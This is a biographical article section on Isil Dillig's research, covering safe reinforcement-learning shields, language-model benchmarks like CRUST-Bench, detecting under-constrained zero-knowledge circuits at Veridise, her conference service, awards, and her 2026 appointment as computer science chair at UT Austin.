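In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, Bastani (2019) proposed a shield that switches between a robot's learned controller and a backup while the robot runs. Before each action, the shield simulates taking it and then following the backup, for instance by braking. If the robot could still stop safely, the shield allows the action. Otherwise, the backup takes over immediately. This keeps the robot safe but can prevent it from completing its task, because the backup is not designed to do so. A robot that meets an obstacle on the way to its goal may repeatedly try to proceed and brake, without ever learning to go around.

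Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replace the braking with planning. When the proposed action fails the check, their method, DMPS, searches through sequences of actions, five steps deep in the main experiments. It keeps only those from which the robot could still stop safely at every step, then picks the one with the highest expected reward, counting both the reward earned during the plan and the learned controller's estimate of later reward. The robot takes the first action in that sequence, and the process starts again. If the planner finds no safe sequence, the robot uses the old backup.

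The controller learns from the planner's actions, and its improved reward estimates lead to better plans. Banerjee and colleagues also prove that, given enough search, the difference in reward between the plan and the best possible recovery shrinks exponentially as the planner looks further ahead.

The safety guarantee requires a perfect model of the environment, with no randomness. This assumption is stronger than REVEL's, which allows a range of outcomes for each action.

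Five of the 13 simulated tasks had fixed surroundings, and neither DMPS nor the original shielding method had to intervene in any of them after training. The other eight had moving obstacles, such as rotating walls with a small gap around the goal, and across these DMPS intervened 76% less often than the original method. The hardest task had two thick rotating walls. With a robot that could accelerate in any direction, DMPS intervened 24 times per attempt there and the original method 240 times. DMPS earned a return of 13.0 and the original method −0.9, because most of the original method's robots never got past the first wall. With one thin wall and the same kind of robot, both methods earned 11.6, so the planner helps mainly where braking would leave the robot stuck.

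Planning took 0.4 seconds per step when the shield was activated, which is slow for a moving vehicle, although the code was unoptimised Python running on one processor core. The DMPS paper left random environments for future work. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026), which cites it, uses learned statistical models of the environment.

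### Language models

Dillig has also combined language models with constraint solvers. *Satisfiability-Aided Language Models* (2023), which she wrote with Xi Ye, Jocelyn Chen and Greg Durrett, divides a reasoning problem between the two. In a puzzle where Ann is twice as old as Bob and their ages add up to 30, the language model writes the constraints, a = 2b and a + b = 30, and the solver works out that Ann is 20 and Bob is 10. The solver makes no mistakes in the deduction, but it can't detect errors in the model's translation of the puzzle. Language models in 2023 often made mistakes when reasoning over several steps, but they have since become much better at it without a solver.

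*CRUST-Bench* (Khatry, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which Dillig coauthored, tests how well language models translate old C software into Rust, a newer language. C programmers manage memory by hand, and their mistakes cause many security flaws. Rust's compiler rejects code that could misuse memory, unless the programmer marks it as "unsafe". Existing translation tools rely heavily on that exception, which gives up most of the benefit, so the benchmark's task is to produce safe Rust.

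The benchmark consists of 100 C projects from GitHub, which average 958 lines of code; the largest has 25,436. For each project, the researchers wrote a Rust interface, which lists the data types and functions that the translation must provide but leaves the functions empty. They also adapted the project's tests to Rust. A translation succeeds if it implements the whole interface, compiles and passes every test. The researchers translated 20 projects by hand to check that the interfaces were workable.

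OpenAI's o1 did best on the first attempt, succeeding on 15 of the 100 projects. It and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet were the two strongest models overall. When the researchers gave the models their error messages and up to three rounds to make repairs, the best results rose to between 32% and 37%. SWE-agent, a system that lets a model edit and rerun code on its own, did no better than this simple loop. Much stronger models have since replaced all of these, so the scores only show how hard the task was for models in early 2025.

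Passing the tests is weaker evidence of correctness than the proofs in Dillig's earlier work. In a sample of 25 projects, the original C tests ran only 67% of the code on average, so a translation could pass and still have errors in the rest.

Dillig discussed automating software development in the 2022 UT Austin interview and spoke about neurosymbolic program synthesis at PLDI in 2025. She has made no known public statements about AI risk or regulation.

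## Students, company, professional service and the department chair, 2013–2026

Dillig leads UToPiA, a research group at UT Austin that works on program analysis, verification and synthesis. Her homepage lists two postdoctoral researchers and 11 PhD students, but the list is out of date. It still includes Shankara Pailoor and Ben Mariano, who have left the group for Veridise, the blockchain-security company she co-founded.

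Four people on the list have a second adviser. Joydeep Biswas, with whom Dillig has published several papers on robots, co-advises the postdoc Kia Rahmani and the student Noah Patton. Ken McMillan, who coauthored the 2013 paper on loop invariants, co-advises Ruijie Fang, and Chaudhuri co-advises Han Zhong.

The publication list at UT Austin has 13 papers that Dillig wrote with Greg Durrett between 2020 and 2025. Several of the early ones present ways to generate regular expressions, which are patterns for searching text, from descriptions in ordinary language. The list also has 24 papers she wrote with Yu Feng between 2014 and 2024, starting with one on a tool for detecting Android malware. Feng completed a PhD with Dillig and became a professor at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Erales (2023) observed in *Isil Dillig Named Texas 10 Award Winner* that Dillig hires her students,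 whereas most professors help theirs find jobs. Besides Pailoor and Mariano, the former UToPiA researchers who joined Veridise include Kostas Ferles, Ben Sepanski and Jacob Van Geffen.

### Veridise

A blockchain is a shared record of transactions that no single party controls. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that can hold money and pay it out automatically, so an error in the program can let an attacker take the money.

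UToPiA began studying smart contracts in 2018. In an interview for Veridise's *Meet our team* series, Dillig recalls that her PhD student Jon Stephens was working on them while Feng was doing similar research in California. She visited Feng in December 2021 to start a collaboration. On a hike during the visit, Feng suggested founding a company, and the two teamed up with Stephens and Feng's student Yanju Chen. They then began talking to investors. Dillig's account in the remarks Erales quotes is slightly different, with investors who had seen her research approaching her.

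Veridise's *Our blockchain security company* says the company was founded in 2021, but Veridise gave the year as 2022 when it announced $4.7 million in seed funding from investors led by Polychain Capital. Feng was chief executive at the time. Stephens later took over, with Dillig as president and a staff of more than 35. Dillig's doctoral adviser, Alex Aiken, also advises the company.

Veridise audits customers' code for security errors. Dillig said in the interview that blockchain developers rely too much on outside audits and should have automated tools that find errors as they write. She spoke briefly about AI when asked, calling it "both exciting and scary" and giving WormGPT, a chatbot for malicious hackers, as an example of a worrying use. She has otherwise not spoken publicly about the risks of AI.

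### Zero-knowledge proofs and missing constraints

The research closest to Veridise's business is about zero-knowledge proofs. In such a proof, a prover convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. TornadoCash, a service on the Ethereum blockchain, uses these proofs to hide who is paying whom. A user who withdraws money proves that they made one of the deposits, without revealing which.

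The verifier checks a proof that the prover knows values satisfying a set of polynomial equations, called a circuit, instead of rerunning the prover's computation. The developer must ensure that the equations match the computation. A compiler writes most of them but can't derive them all, so developers write many by hand. If they leave one out, the circuit may be under-constrained, meaning it allows more than one output for the same input. A dishonest prover can then choose a wrong output and still pass the check.

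Pailoor, Chen and colleagues, in *Automated Detection of Under-Constrained Circuits in Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, presented a tool for finding such errors, QED², at PLDI in 2023. Dillig was a coauthor. Their main example is a decoder from the standard library of Circom, a popular language for writing circuits. The decoder turns a number x into a row of zeros with a single 1 at position x. With two positions, 0 and 1, its equations are:

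x · out₀ = 0

(x − 1) · out₁ = 0

out₀ + out₁ = s

s · (s − 1) = 0

For x = 1, the correct output is out₀ = 0 and out₁ = 1. The first equation forces out₀ to be 0. But the second becomes 0 · out₁ = 0, which is true for any out₁, and the last two only require out₁ to be 0 or 1. The output (0, 0) therefore also passes, so an attacker can "prove" that it is the correct code for 1.

The repaired decoder tests each position i separately. It takes the difference d = x − i and an extra value w that the prover supplies, and requires:

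outᵢ = 1 − d · w

d · outᵢ = 0

The first equation makes outᵢ equal to 1 if d is 0, and the second makes it 0 otherwise, so the prover cannot choose its value.

In principle, an SMT solver can find these errors directly. It takes two copies of the equations with the same input and looks for a solution in which the outputs differ. In practice the question is usually too hard, partly because the arithmetic is modulo a prime number, so values wrap around. QED² makes it easier by keeping a list of the values that the input is known to determine, and works as follows:

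1. It extends the list by simple rules. Suppose the equations are s = 3x² + 2 and y = s² − 4. The input x determines s, and s determines y, so both go on the list without any call to the solver.
2. When the rules get stuck, it picks a remaining value and asks the solver whether that value can differ between the two copies. The solver may assume that everything already on the list is equal in both, which simplifies the problem.
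3. If the value can't differ, QED² adds it to the list and returns to the rules. If the value is an output and it can differ, the circuit is under-constrained, and the two solutions are the evidence.
4. If every output is on the list, the circuit is properly constrained. If QED² can make no more progress, it answers "unknown".

QED² found the decoder's error in 15 seconds and verified the repaired version in under 10.

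Pailoor and colleagues ran the tool on 163 circuits from Circom's standard library, with a limit of 10 minutes each. It solved 114 of them (70%), proving that 101 were properly constrained and 13 were not. The 13 came from eight templates, the reusable pieces of code from which developers build circuits, and the errors were previously unknown. QED² solved 86% of the circuits with fewer than 100 equations but only seven of the 25 with 1,000 or more.

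QED² solved 63% of the 104 circuits from the library's most security-critical templates, while its rules alone solved 52% and its solver alone solved 37%. Some of the failures involved a component that adds points on an elliptic curve, because proving that its output is unique amounts to proving a theorem from a 2007 research paper. QED² could quickly solve six more circuits if the researchers supplied the theorem as an assumption.

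A circuit's output can be unique but wrong. A circuit that always returned 0 would pass the test, whatever it was supposed to compute. A correct circuit can also fail the test, because a developer may deliberately allow several outputs, such as either square root of a number. Coda, a later system that Dillig also worked on, lets developers state what a circuit should compute and then prove that it does. According to Veridise's *Zero-Knowledge Security Research*, rewriting 79 existing circuits in Coda revealed six unknown vulnerabilities, and the company has used the technique in its audits.

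Dillig has a commercial interest in this work. Five of the 2023 paper's ten authors, including Dillig, list Veridise as their affiliation. The company's tool Picus builds on the paper, and customers have more reason to pay for audits if they believe that missing constraints are common and expensive. Anyone can easily confirm the errors by putting the two solutions into the equations, but the paper's account of the damage needs more caution. Pailoor and colleagues write that thieves have stolen several million dollars' worth of cryptocurrency through under-constrained circuits, and describe TornadoCash as a real-world attack. But the announcement they cite for that attack is titled "Tornado.cash got hacked. By us", which suggests that the developers exploited the error themselves before a thief could.

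Other groups have since worked on the problem. In *AC4* (2024), Chen, Li and colleagues reported a 29% improvement over Picus in the share of circuits their tool could check. *zkFuzz* (2025) also covers cases where a program is supposed to stop with an error. If the equations leave out the check that stops it, a dishonest prover can skip the check. The paper reports a bug of this kind in a real circuit, which the circuit's developers confirmed, and argues that earlier definitions of the problem could not capture it.

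### Professional service

Programming languages researchers publish mainly at conferences, so the people who select the papers have considerable influence. In 2019, Dillig and Serdar Tasiran co-chaired Computer Aided Verification (CAV), a leading conference on formal methods. The proceedings they edited, *Computer Aided Verification* (2019), contain 67 of the 258 papers submitted, or about one in four.

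In 2022 Dillig was program chair of PLDI, with Ranjit Jhala as general chair. A program chair chooses the committee that reviews the submissions. ACM's *SIGPLAN Diversity Policy* tells chairs to avoid the appearance of favouring their own students and collaborators, and requires the Executive Committee to approve their choices. She also sat on PLDI's steering committee as a former program chair.

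Dillig ran or helped run five student research competitions at PLDI and OOPSLA between 2013 and 2015, and the Programming Languages Mentoring Workshop at POPL in 2016. The workshop began in 2012 and introduces newcomers to research in the field.

Dillig served on the SIGPLAN Executive Committee from 2021 to 2024, according to the roster on ACM's *SIGPLAN* page. SIGPLAN's members elect the committee every three years to run the organisation. Her homepage still lists her as a committee member and as co-chair of SIGPLAN's awards with Tony Hosking. She has probably left the awards post too, since Niki Vazou, a member of the 2024–2027 committee, now handles nominations for the Robin Milner Young Researcher Award.

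### Teaching and honours

Dillig teaches automated logical reasoning and an honours course in discrete mathematics, the mathematics of separate objects such as whole numbers and networks. The honours course has a reputation for being hard. She told the university's magazine, the *Alcalde*, that she asks for volunteers to solve problems at the board, explains their work as they write, and has the class discuss any mistakes. In 2023 the *Alcalde* gave her a Texas 10 award, which goes to ten UT Austin faculty members each year. She has also won the College of Natural Sciences' Teaching Excellence Award.

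Two research honours came in 2015, a Sloan Research Fellowship and a CAREER award from the National Science Foundation (NSF), the US agency that funds basic research. Both support researchers early in their careers. Eight of her papers have won best-paper or distinguished-paper awards:

| Year | Conference | Subject of the paper |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | ETAPS | Finding programs that an attacker can slow to a halt through their regular expressions |
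| 2017 | OOPSLA | Generating database queries from ordinary language |
| 2018 | PLDI | Neo, which learns from failed candidates |
| 2019 | PLDI | Charon, which checks the robustness of neural networks |
| 2020 | OOPSLA | Generating rules that limit a program's access to the operating system |
| 2021 | CHI | Generating charts with program synthesis |
| 2022 | POPL | Generating recursive programs, with Chaudhuri |
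| 2023 | EuroSys | Chipmunk, which tests whether file systems keep data intact after a crash |

Valentin Wüstholz, then a postdoc at UT Austin, co-wrote the paper that won the ETAPS award. The list of awards on Dillig's homepage omits the EuroSys paper, another sign that the page is out of date.

In 2025 Dillig received the $2,500 Robin Milner Young Researcher Award. Candidates are normally eligible for 20 years after starting graduate school or full-time work, and Dillig had finished her undergraduate degree 19 years earlier. The citation in ACM SIGPLAN's *Robin Milner Young Researcher Award* credits her with "seminal results" in abductive inference, neurosymbolic programming and solver-based reasoning, and with early work on combining machine learning with formal methods, including using reinforcement learning to guide verification and synthesis. It also recognizes her mentoring and service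 to the field.

Award committees write citations to praise winners, so this one lists no weaknesses and doesn't compare her results with other people's. However, none of the seven selection committee members appears as a coauthor on her publication list.

### Chair of computer science

Dillig became vice chair of the department in 2025, when Peter Stone, who works on AI and robotics, succeeded Don Fussell as chair. The department then had nearly 5,000 students, according to Davidson's *Peter Stone to Lead UT Department of Computer Science as Chair* (2025).

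Stone held the post for only a year because the university was reorganising. UT Austin News reported in *UT Launches New School of Computing* (2026) that the regents had approved a School of Computing within the College of Natural Sciences on 19 February 2026. The university planned to recruit for 50 faculty positions and open the school that autumn. The school combines the Department of Computer Science, the School of Information and the Department of Statistics and Data Sciences. The university's president, Jim Davis, wrote in *A New School of Computing Within the College of Natural Sciences* that students keep their existing degree programmes but get access to more courses. Stone became head of the school, and Dillig took over the Department of Computer Science.

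Davidson announced her appointment on 25 August 2026, along with that of Etienne Vouga as vice chair. The two began by asking faculty, staff and students for ideas. They set out four priorities:

- recruiting and keeping faculty
- improving support for students and administrative staff
- preserving the department's collaborative culture as it grows and joins the school
- strengthening its position within the school and the university.

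The announcement gave no targets or dates for any of these. Dillig said the most valuable computer science education would combine technical rigour with work across disciplines, because AI was "becoming infrastructure" and graduates would need to understand how technology interacts with the wider world.
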